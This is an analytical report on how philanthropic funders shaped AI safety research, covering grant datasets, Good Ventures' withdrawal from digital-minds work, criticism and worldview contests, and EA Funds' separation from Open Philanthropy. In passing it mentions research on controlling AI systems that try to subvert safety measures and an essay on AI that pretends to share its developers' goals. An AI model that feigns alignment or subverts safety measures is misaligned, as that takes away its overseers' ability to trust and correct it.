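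## What evidence is there that funding shaped which AI risks were studied?

Showing that funding narrowed the study of AI risk would require a line of work that lost support because of a funder's preferences, and some way to tell what would have happened otherwise. Ideally, a donor would drop one of two equally promising questions for reasons unrelated to its quality. If researchers then found no other donor for that question and abandoned it, but kept working on the other, the first donor's preference would be the likely cause. Nobody has run that experiment. The closest case was in 2024, when Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including at least one that Open Philanthropy's staff still wanted to support.

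### What grant records show

Manifund, a charitable funding platform, compiles a public database called Trace, which covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003. An AI system sorts most of the grants by cause and may make mistakes. Manifund guesses at donations that funders don't report. According to its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Trace total for one large fund is an estimated $47 million, of which only 9 per cent can be itemised.

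A smaller dataset, in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), sorts $764 million of individual grants by the kind of work they paid for. It includes government money and covers grants up to June 2026.

| Kind of work | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building, such as training, fellowships and large government programmes | $326 million | 43% |
| Evaluations, mostly tests for dangerous abilities | $97 million | 13% |
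| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | $1 million | 0.1% |
| All other named kinds, including governance and robustness | $256 million | 34% |
| Mixed or unclassified | $84 million | 11% |

By the same dataset's count, papers on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, even though the field appears to have received little funding. Companies such as Anthropic did a lot of this research themselves, investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and some of the training in the table's first row produces interpretability researchers. About $66 million of the evaluations money came from Canada, Australia and the European Union, so it is weak evidence of what philanthropists preferred to fund.

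The dataset also omits a lot of funding. It lists $177 million of individual grants from Open Philanthropy over the whole period, which is less than the $196 million that Cremer and Kemp had already found for AI in December 2021. Manifund reports that the funder's own database also omits a $160 million grant, announced in July 2026, to an organisation called Resolution, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert safety measures.

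Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) groups the funder's past successes under visibility, safeguards and capacity. The nine examples include tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, public data on AI progress, methods for checking AI-written code, and courses that had trained more than 4,500 people. None is a campaign to slow or stop AI, although one, research on enforcement mechanisms built into computer chips, could help governments police a slowdown. A funder picks such examples to attract other donors, so they may be more conventional than its grants as a whole.

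Even a complete list of grants would not show what a funder turned down. Suppose a funder makes 80 grants for testing AI models and 20 for studying how AI might weaken democratic institutions. It would seem to prefer testing, even if 800 people had applied to do testing and 20 to study institutions, which would mean it accepted a tenth of the first group and everyone in the second. The second group might be small because other people assumed they would be refused. For Coefficient, there are often no rejected applications to examine because, as Manifund notes, most of its grants come from its staff's own research.

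Successful grants can also be hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy's public list of awards, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, includes $615,000 for a specific project, the University of Illinois's work on a cryptographic method for auditing AI systems. But it also includes almost $3 million in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which could choose which questions to study.

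AI safety research grew while Open Philanthropy's spending on it fell, which suggests that its money did not control the amount of research. According to totals in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the funder's spending on technical safety fell from a peak of $82 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. Over the same years, the number of safety papers posted online rose from 351 to 2,191. Papers lag behind grants, and changes in how the funder classified its spending may explain part of the fall, but the sixfold rise in papers must have had other sources of support.

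Coefficient Giving thinks its own judgement held back technical safety research. It admits that it was slow to act on the view that more capable AI had made this research more worthwhile, and that by 2025 it was "playing catch-up". It was glad that a smaller independent fund had supported such work in the meantime. This is good evidence that one funder's mistake can delay a whole type of research, though the mistake was about how much to spend, not which dangers to take seriously.

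### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told effective altruists that Good Ventures would leave a handful of smaller areas. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) said these areas accounted for less than 5 per cent of the foundation's annual grantmaking and that, by default, it did not plan to enter new causes in the near term. He apologised to the affected grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

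Most of the areas that readers could identify concerned animals, such as farmed shrimp and insects. The one AI area was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had been interested in this as a new area, and Berger invited other donors to get in touch about it. The case is unusually informative because the specialists thought the work promising but Open Philanthropy's own donors declined to fund it, so the specialists' view of its quality cannot explain the decision.

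In replies under Berger's post, Moskovitz said he believed the areas were valuable in expectation. But every cause he supported also took energy, attention and political influence, and he wanted to use those where he felt more conviction. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, though he later stressed that he was not arguing against the research. He had disagreed with the results of so many grants that he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He hoped other donors would fund the areas he was leaving.

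Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, gives a harsher account in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (2025), a podcast interview. He claims that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that projects then had to be obviously safe for that reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The interviewers warn that the conversation is one-sided, and Habryka had a grievance because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding some of his projects. Moskovitz thought "PR" was too narrow a term for his concerns, but the two men agree on the main point, that Moskovitz had set limits his advisers would not have chosen.

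The decision affected grantees quickly. Good Ventures had supported much of the work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Another foundation promised to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects no longer had secure funding. A member of the organisation thought it had also lost significant money for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative and said that short-term funds had replaced some of the money. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's impression of how other people felt and conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions. He said he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it.

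By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to proposals on digital minds. Work on the subject had continued in the meantime. Manifund lists a private digital minds fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and reports that Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, supports work on AI welfare. The episode shows that one couple's preferences decided what the field's largest funder would support. Nobody counted the people studying digital minds before and after, so it is unknown whether their number fell as a result.

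Good Ventures also set political limits on what it would fund. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that some conservative groups might do helpful work on AI policy but not suit the foundation. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, said the team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to other donors and had millions of dollars available for them, but had found few good ones despite years of searching. A critic replied that the funder had partly caused the shortage, because people who expect a refusal don't found organisations. Both could be right, and no database would record the applications those people never wrote.

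Donors' values have since affected another grant process. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn in funding the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where part-time evaluators recommend grants. According to Manifund, the head of the company that runs the process acknowledged that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go forward. The company did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. In October SFF withdrew the rest of a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The reason it gave was not the quality of his research but public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values.

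### Studies of a shared culture

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) also looks for narrowing in how the field recruits and argues. It examines online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions, and concludes that circles interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other, because forums and career advisers bring in people who later write the papers and forecasts that the next recruits read.

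Ahmed and colleagues open with the example of a computer science student who wants to know whether the technology she is learning to build is ethical. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds related forums, and ends up building language models at a company while reading safety papers in her spare time. Donors pay for many of these steps, though no funder tells her what to think. They also describe how grants from FTX's Future Fund strengthened and expanded the community in 2022.

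*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets this study as a warning about monoculture and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. The study makes a monoculture plausible but cannot measure one, because Ahmed and colleagues described one community closely and largely left aside parallel ones, such as AI ethics. Economists and surgeons also learn from senior colleagues what counts as a good question. Showing that AI safety is unusually uniform, or that donors made it so, would require comparing it with a field that has different funders.

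In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and compared the papers on safety with those on ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race.

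The definitions produced part of this contrast. The models had to put each paper in a single class. The ethics class covered harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, while the safety class covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper on racial bias would normally count as ethics even if its author called it safety research. The definitions do not explain as easily why 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Researchers who mostly measure models will probably learn less about how institutions fail, as Cremer and Kemp feared. But Silva and Oduro measured topics and methods, and did not examine who funded the papers.

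Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025) studies the divide between the same two fields and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on AI safety's direction. Silva and Oduro credit it with using co-author networks to show which researchers are separated from each other. Researchers who rarely write together may miss each other's corrections, regardless of who funds them.

By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed peer-reviewed research on AI safety and found a field much broader than existential risk. Any narrowness is therefore mainly in the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe, not in AI safety work as a whole. That community also depends most on the donors discussed here. This is consistent with Cremer and Kemp's argument but doesn't prove it, because people who worry about extinction would naturally apply to donors who share that worry.

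Interviews with insiders are limited in a different way, because people who left the field, or never found a way in, would know more about what it excluded. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed AI safety researchers in 2023 and early 2024. It asked them whether their community had made any big mistakes, and asked them not to defer to other people's opinions. All of them were already at least partly persuaded that AI poses an existential risk.

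Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a journal issue whose editors blame another source of money. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports their argument that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what people can say in mainstream computer science. If that is right, a researcher who leaves philanthropic funding for a company or a company-funded laboratory may face a different set of limits there.

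### What happened to the idea of slowing AI

Cremer and Kemp complained that the field seldom proposed slowing or halting AI. If the largest funder had been suppressing this idea, the idea should have stayed marginal for as long as that funder dominated, which can be checked.

The idea of slowing AI development, once marginal, became more prominent from 2023. In March of that year, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, shifted from technical research to communications and policy and argued for an international halt. By 2026 Manifund listed speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among Jaan Tallinn's priorities for his giving through the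 Survival and Flourishing Fund.

How much money went to such efforts is uncertain. SFF gave about $35 million in 2025, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns about 86 per cent of that to AI. Its author used the websites of 89 organisations to sort each into one or two causes. These categories are too coarse to separate campaigns to restrict AI from technical research on making it safer.

Most of the people behind this turn were not Open Philanthropy's donors, but they too relied on technology fortunes, including those of Tallinn, Musk and Buterin. The largest funder could not have kept the idea out of the debate, but the idea still benefited from wealthy patrons. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a second donor best protects a neglected method when the two donors have different preferences.

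The release of ChatGPT makes this test harder to interpret. Many people had thought a moratorium was both unnecessary and impossible, but after the release politicians and the public took dangerous AI more seriously. Researchers who had dismissed a halt as infeasible could have changed their minds without any change in their funding, so their silence in 2021 may have had nothing to do with money.

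There is some evidence that grantmakers favoured research over advocacy. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the teams awarding the grants had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate. He suspected that grantmakers were more comfortable with the kind of work they knew. He had an obvious interest in more money for advocacy, and the ratio alone doesn't show bias. Muehlhauser gave a reason for the imbalance. He argued that public persuasion has limited effect while the evidence of danger is unclear, and that most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working out of public view for years.

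Slower routes to catastrophe also gained attention. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes a decisive disaster from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions build up until society cannot recover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments without an AI revolt. Cremer and Kemp had asked for research of this kind.

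Open Philanthropy funded some research on related risks. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists work by Open Philanthropy staff on how a small group of people could use AI to seize power. That danger lies as much in political institutions as in an AI with the wrong goals. The funders of the other research on related risks are harder to trace, because a grant to study gradual loss of control would probably be recorded as governance or general support.

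### Dissent that found money

Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its grants. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", meaning that transformative AI would arrive soon, improve quickly, change the economy enormously and perhaps cause a catastrophe. The team wrote long public reports on each hypothesis. Carlsmith recalls that they wrote for thoughtful readers who did not trust the staff, so that those readers could follow the reasoning and either accept it or say where it went wrong.

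The grantmaker published reports setting out its assumptions in detail, which suggests it wasn't trying to protect them from criticism. But the reports also made it one of the field's main sources of ideas, and applicants could read what it believed about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Ambitious applicants could learn which views to adopt, even from reports written to invite disagreement.

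Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view and that staff working on AI often disagreed about which grants to recommend. His own view since 2010 had been that if anyone built superintelligence in anything close to current conditions, probably everyone would die or be severely disempowered, though he was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he differed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and one of the field's most pessimistic writers, mainly in how confident a person could reasonably be.

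This is good evidence that the funder did not have one official doctrine. It is weaker evidence that the funder welcomed all views, since everyone in the example thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic. A better test would be how the funder treated people who reject that premise.

David Thorstad, a philosopher now at Vanderbilt University, is the best-known of these critics. He thinks existential risk is not very high and has published several papers against longtermist estimates of it. Much of this work began at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which had close ties to effective altruism. In *David Thorstad*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, he said that the contract for his three-year post there required him to spend half his time on longtermism. He used some of that time to argue against it. His career shows that an institution close to the movement paid a critic to study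 longtermism. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy knowingly supported one, because it is not clear which donor paid for the post. Pierson and Gibert had received a grant from within effective altruism to start their podcast, and kept editorial control.

Thorstad nevertheless thinks money has distorted his discipline. He says extinction risks from AI drew philanthropic funding and media attention that universities could not easily match, and that this made it harder for academics to keep working on the problems they considered central. A funder can therefore tolerate its critics and still change what most people in a field work on. Pierson and Gibert were less sure, pointing out that many jobs and grants in AI ethics had nothing to do with existential risk.

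Unfashionable research has also started without the largest funder. In August 2023, four people with budgets from Manifund gave $143,000 to launch Timaeus, a small AI safety research group. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million. The early money gave Timaeus time to produce results that a bigger funder could judge. Manifund published this account while raising money for the same regranting programme, so it had reason to choose a success.

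Habryka is a more surprising example. In 2024 he told Moskovitz that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were probably bad for the world. Two years later, Manifund listed Moskovitz among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform launched by Habryka, with a planned contribution of about $5 million. The criticism did not permanently stop Moskovitz from supporting Habryka's work. But Habryka was already well known, and a junior researcher might not expect the same tolerance.

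### Did the agreement come before the money?

Part of the field's uniformity is older than its large donors. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, and for years it relied on a small group of private supporters. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI and Bostrom's institute produced most of the influential early articles and supplied concepts that researchers still use, such as alignment and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to accept correction). They trace the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" partly to the influence of the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Open Philanthropy began making large grants for AI more than a decade after MIRI's founding, so it could not have created this shared outlook, though it could help spread it.

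Recruitment is therefore a partial alternative to the funding explanation, but the two overlap because donors also fund recruitment. Field-building is the largest item in the grants table above. MATS, a training programme that Open Philanthropy supported, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. A donor who expands such a programme can spread its mentors' views even if the donor doesn't hold them.

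Researchers may also agree because the evidence changed. Agent foundations, MIRI's early speciality, was an attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal artificial agent would reason before anyone could build one. It was central to the field in the 2010s. When large language models arrived, researchers could run experiments on real systems, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* describes donors as no longer convinced by the older theory. Many researchers lost interest at the same time, and MIRI itself moved to policy. The decline could therefore reflect new evidence as well as the loss of funder interest that the critics predicted.

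Some researchers still want funding for this older style of work. A small fund for research on corrigibility received more than 100 applications for its first round in 2026 and, Manifund reports, awarded $132,000 to eight of them. With so little money available, the fund would have rejected many applicants even if most of the proposals were good, but most may also have been poor. The figures are equally consistent with the subject being neglected and with it being unpromising.

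The same doubt affects every explanation based on the quality of proposals. The former head of the Center for AI Policy compared AI safety funders with public grant programmes he had once helped to run. He found that the public programmes scored each application against written criteria and published the results. He concluded that the main AI safety funders applied no formal criteria to most governance grants, and that the corrections they sent him before publication did not change this. Without formal criteria, rejected applicants and anyone studying the pattern of rejections cannot tell whether the funder thought the work was weak or didn't want it done. Informal judgement may well still pick better projects than a points system, especially in a new field.

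## What did funders do in response?

Funders responded to the criticism by paying people to criticise them, and some gave up a little control over grants. Paying for criticism is the smaller concession, because a funder can award a prize and still reject the argument, whereas giving up control lets somebody else spend money in ways the funder may dislike.

### $120,000 for criticism

In the December 2021 thread about Cremer and Kemp's paper, MacAskill and the head of EA Funds offered to support critical work. Three months later, organisers within effective altruism announced a writing contest for criticism of the movement. They set aside $100,000 for prizes and said they might add another $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment" (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Teperowski Monrad, 2022, *Announcing a contest*). The money came from a regranting programme run by FTX's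 Future Fund. The organisers worried that members would come to defer too much, and quoted a warning by MacAskill about movements in which people must believe certain things to get funding.

The original panel of 13 included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, several people from the Centre for Effective Altruism, an independent blogger and two doctoral students. At least two judges voted on every entry, and no judge had a veto, so that prizes would not go only to pieces nobody objected to. The panel received 341 entries and disqualified about 45, mostly for being too old. It divided $120,000 among 31 winners and did not award the extra $100,000 that was available.

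Alex Bates won the largest award, $25,000, for two linked pieces on GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their cost-effectiveness. Bates rebuilt GiveWell's model and showed that it didn't account enough for uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra used the amount of computation performed by evolution as a rough upper limit on the amount developers would need. Lin objected that this works only if developers can specify a set of possible designs that contains a successful one and can be searched efficiently, which nobody knew how to do. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for a new framework for population ethics.

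The best-documented effect on funding came from an entry by Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant, which won $1,000. It argued that GiveWell had overrated deworming programmes by neglecting how their benefits fade. GiveWell agreed that allowing for this would lower its estimate, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. It planned more research before settling on a new estimate. This is good evidence that criticism could affect a funder's calculations, but the dollar figures concern past grants, and deworming is unrelated to existential risk.

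### Prizes for changing a funder's mind about AI

The Future Fund also offered money to anyone who could change its views. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022) that the fund's interest in AI depended on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough. They thought it quite possible that their concern with AI was a misguided sideshow, that they should focus even more on AI, or that they were working on the wrong parts of the problem.

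They published three probabilities and said how much an essay would have to change each one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means, roughly, AI that could replace human workers in any job at low cost.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Wins $500,000 by moving it to | Wins $1.5 million by moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
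| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Smaller prizes, from $15,000 to $200,000, would go to useful essays that did not move the numbers as far. The fund would judge the entries itself, but a second jury would check some of the most popular ones. The company Good Judgment would choose this jury from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in the near future. The fund promised to pay an entrant at least $200,000 if the jury thought it had wrongly withheld one of its biggest prizes, with one such award available for each of the three claims.

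A reader immediately noticed a gap in the design. Someone who persuaded the fund that it was working on the wrong parts of the AI problem could not win, because that would not have changed any of the three probabilities. Beckstead did not dispute this, and answered that the fund had started with questions it could explain and judge fairly cleanly. The same reader pointed out that the value of AI work also depends on how hard the problem is. If solving it costs ten times as much as the fund believes, each dollar does a tenth as much good, just as it would if the risk were 1.5 per cent instead of 15. An essay showing that the problem was that much harder could change the fund's budget as much as one showing that the risk was that much lower, but only the essay about risk would qualify for the large prizes.

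FTX went bankrupt before the deadline, and the fund's staff resigned without naming any winners. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid and suggested that people who had started essays submit them to a contest Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

In that much smaller contest, Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for six essays on either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were its own employees, whose names it kept secret so that entrants could not write for a particular person. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent on the first question and from about 5 to 50 per cent on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's mark depended on whether it raised considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

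Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. Most winners thought the danger was smaller or further off than the judges did. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won $50,000 for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and Quintin Pope won the same amount for criticising an argument, based on human evolution, that AI would suddenly become much more dangerous. David Wheaton, who won $37,500, estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that an AI would by default only pretend to share its developers' goals. Bates won again, for an essay on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records the $225,000 award.

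Open Philanthropy later gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, because it considered the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had not funded the tournament beforehand, but in December 2022, before it announced the contest's rules, it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. A funder trying to protect its beliefs from challenge would probably not have done this.

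The winning essays had little visible effect. In the comments on the same EA Forum announcement, Schukraft said he would not interpret them as "collectively moving our views a ton". He added that a contest for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's views would naturally select essays more sceptical than its staff. Readers asked which arguments had changed a judge's mind, and how, but got no answer there. One was upset that the list of winners made Open Philanthropy seem to have become less worried about AI just when the danger was most urgent. Nobody has identified an AI grant or research programme that changed because of the contest.

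When the contest opened, David Thorstad, the philosopher who had criticised longtermist estimates of risk, asked for a broader panel. He said that a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily appoint at most one or two of its own people and otherwise use outside experts. The organiser shared his concern about groupthink and admitted that staff might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style, but said that the purpose was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking and that an outsider could not easily tell what had done that. That is a good reason to use staff, but a critic who thinks the staff are badly chosen has little reason to accept them as judges. A second jury like the Future Fund's would have met some of this objection.

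### Which criticism won

The charge in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* was that the movement rewards "shallow" criticism and resists the "deep" kind. The two contests that paid out allow a rough test. Going by the entries' titles and the judges' summaries, their winners had these main targets:

| Main target | 2022 winners | 2022 prize money | 2023 winners | 2023 prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
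| An estimate or factual belief | 6 | $33,000 | 5 | $200,000 |
| A method or moral framework | 14 | $60,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| How organisations are run, or how members live and argue | 9 | $25,000 | 0 | $0 |
| The distribution of money and power | 1 | $1,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Unknown, because the entry is private | 1 | $1,000 | 0 | $0 |

The 2023 column is weak evidence of how open the judges were. Both questions asked for a probability, so even a good essay about the power of donors would have been off topic.

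The 2022 contest had no such restriction, and its results contradict part of the charge. Half the money went to criticism of methods or moral frameworks, including work that was deep by the critics' own standard. Gloor rejected the usual starting point of population ethics. Richard Pettigrew challenged the use of expected utility in arguments for longtermism, and the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned effective altruism as a whole. The judges also gave $5,000 to Nuño Sempere, who estimated that $200 million of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform had done less good than its grants for global health and development.

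The charge is much better supported on money and power. The only winner in that row, Jan Kulveit's *Ways money can make things worse*, listed problems that funders should watch for. Some of the other classifications are debatable. An anonymous review of the Centre for Effective Altruism won $5,000 for finding too few staff, too few evaluations of its projects and poor communication, which could count as criticism of a powerful organisation. Even if the review were counted in the same row as Kulveit's piece, that row would have only 5 per cent of the prize money.

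This could mean that few people entered such work. One entry in eleven won a prize, so if eleven entries had been about power, a single winner would match the overall rate. If fifty had been, the judges would have been much harder on them than on other entries. The organisers did not publish a breakdown by subject.

One losing entry used GiveWell's moral weights, the values it assigns to outcomes such as saving a life or raising an income, to argue that people in poor countries should have more say in such decisions. A judge who described their own views as left-leaning thought the entry deserved at least $5,000. The judge had doubted that the contest would attract thoughtful criticism of the movement's foundations, and was pleasantly surprised.

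Defenders of the results could reply that structural criticism was often weaker. Vaintrob and colleagues had asked for focused arguments that recommended a specific, realistic change. Correcting a spreadsheet error meets that standard, but a critic who thinks donors have too much power has to design a different institution and show that it would work better. One judge suspected that the more an entry attacked the movement's foundations, the less clear its recommendations were, because few people have time to do both well. The panel made this complaint even about entries it rewarded, and said that Kulveit had not shown the likelihood of the problems he described. Hudson had also called "Democratising Risk" poorly argued and too broad.

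A judge who read 170 entries wrote in *What I learned from the criticism contest* that most people made the same points, some of which dated from 2011. He said this might be because the movement never responds, or because critics don't read what others have written. The judges planned a public list of criticisms, the "EA Bug Tracker", to help tell these explanations apart.

Not every losing entry was vague. The one about Bankman-Fried's donations accused the careers adviser 80,000 Hours of covering him too favourably while he was funding the movement, which was specific enough to check. One judge thought the entry raised an important risk but did not agree with all of it. Nothing suggests that the source of the prize money influenced the judges, but a contest about the movement's dependence on rich donors would have been more convincing if Bankman-Fried's money had not paid for it.

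The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz won $1,000 for criticising the contest. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* (2022), he praised the organisers for paying for public criticism, but listed 21 assumptions he thought the movement made without stating. The critics behind the shallow-and-deep distinction also valued contests, though mainly for finding highly specific faults. They warned members not to treat a contest as proof that "something is being done" about criticism.

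### EA Funds separates from Open Philanthropy

EA Funds made a more costly change in August 2023. It ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants for work on AI risk, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supported the movement itself. Both were supposed to offer applicants an alternative to Open Philanthropy, but *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) describes how closely the two organisations had become connected:

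- Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs and supplied a substantial part of both funds' grant budgets, though most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from elsewhere.
- The chairs of both funds also worked for Open Philanthropy.
- Claire Zabel, who supervised both chairs there, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its head, Caleb Parikh.

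Parikh also reported that some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he or Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary. This is unusually direct evidence for Cremer's claim that people lower down can defer to a funder more than the funder asks, and it came from the head of a grantmaker rather than a rejected applicant.

The two chairs agreed to step down, and EA Funds said it was unlikely to let Open Philanthropy staff chair a fund again. Parikh would meet a different board member. Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match, under which it would add $2 for every $1 that others gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match donors who gave more than $5 million a year in total to the two funds, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel said that matching such gifts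 could make the funds more dependent on the existing major donors.

To get the full $3.5 million, a fund had to raise $1.75 million from others. Open Philanthropy would then have supplied two-thirds of the $5.25 million total, so the match did not end the funds' reliance on its money. But smaller donors now determined how much each fund received, and Open Philanthropy's opinion of the funds mattered less.

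Independence left the funds short of money. Parikh expected the Long-Term Future Fund to raise about $120,000 a month, which the match would increase to $360,000. He thought it could spend $1 million a month on good projects, so it would have to reject some. By 21 December 2023, donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had used up its whole match, while the EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million.

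The separation did less for diversity of thought. The announcement had listed more diverse perspectives as a benefit of separating, but when a reader asked how EA Funds would achieve this, Parikh first said it had no explicit plans to do so. He withdrew that statement after the reader pointed out the inconsistency, and promised a fuller answer. He said he would consider candidates' worldviews when hiring, but was mostly looking for skill and good judgement. An applicant turned down by Open Philanthropy could therefore get a more independent second opinion from EA Funds, but not necessarily from someone with different views.

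Open Philanthropy lists two further grants to EA Funds, totalling $5,026,513, for operating costs and regranting. These may include the matching money. In April 2025, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, by Caleb, Zach and Oscar, said that Open Philanthropy still funded EA Funds' operations but no longer funded its grantmaking. The post announced that EA Funds would join the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which could make it harder for CEA's competitors to get grants. The three acknowledged the tension with their aim of diversifying funding, but thought a stable organisation was worth it.

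The merger brought a different constraint. In *Closing the LTFF, spending down funds, and a new AI fund* (2026), the fund's departing head explained that unusual grants, such as those to individuals or companies, could create legal and reputational risks for CEA. Over time, he had found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought this trade-off was reasonable for CEA but did not want to make it himself. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable, so they closed the fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), which introduced its successor, reports that the old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent almost that much on technical AI safety in 2024.

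The separation changed who approved grants, but it is less clear whether it changed which grants they approved, because EA Funds did not identify any projects that its managers supported after 2023 but would have refused before.

### Coefficient Giving asks for company

By October 2025 the largest funder was itself making some of its critics' arguments. Coefficient Giving, then still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and that other donors could correct its blind spots and make new bets. It also had practical reasons to want other donors, since a conservative policy group is more persuasive with recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy with European ones.

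Many of Coefficient's leading grantees wanted no single source to provide more than a minority of their income. This protects an organisation if a donor leaves, and it also creates an unofficial match for outside donations. If a grantee will take no more than half its money from Good Ventures, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept one from Good Ventures. With a limit of a quarter, each outside dollar would let it accept only about 33 cents. Coefficient had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, and invited people who gave more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about them.

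The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, had a similar scheme. According to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, its donors could pledge to match outside gifts to a grantee, partly to make grantees more independent.

Such arrangements favour organisations that already appeal to several donors. A group with an unpopular research programme may find only one willing funder, and a limit on that funder's share would keep the group small. Matching can therefore protect established grantees from losing a donor without helping the dissenting work that Cremer and Kemp wanted.

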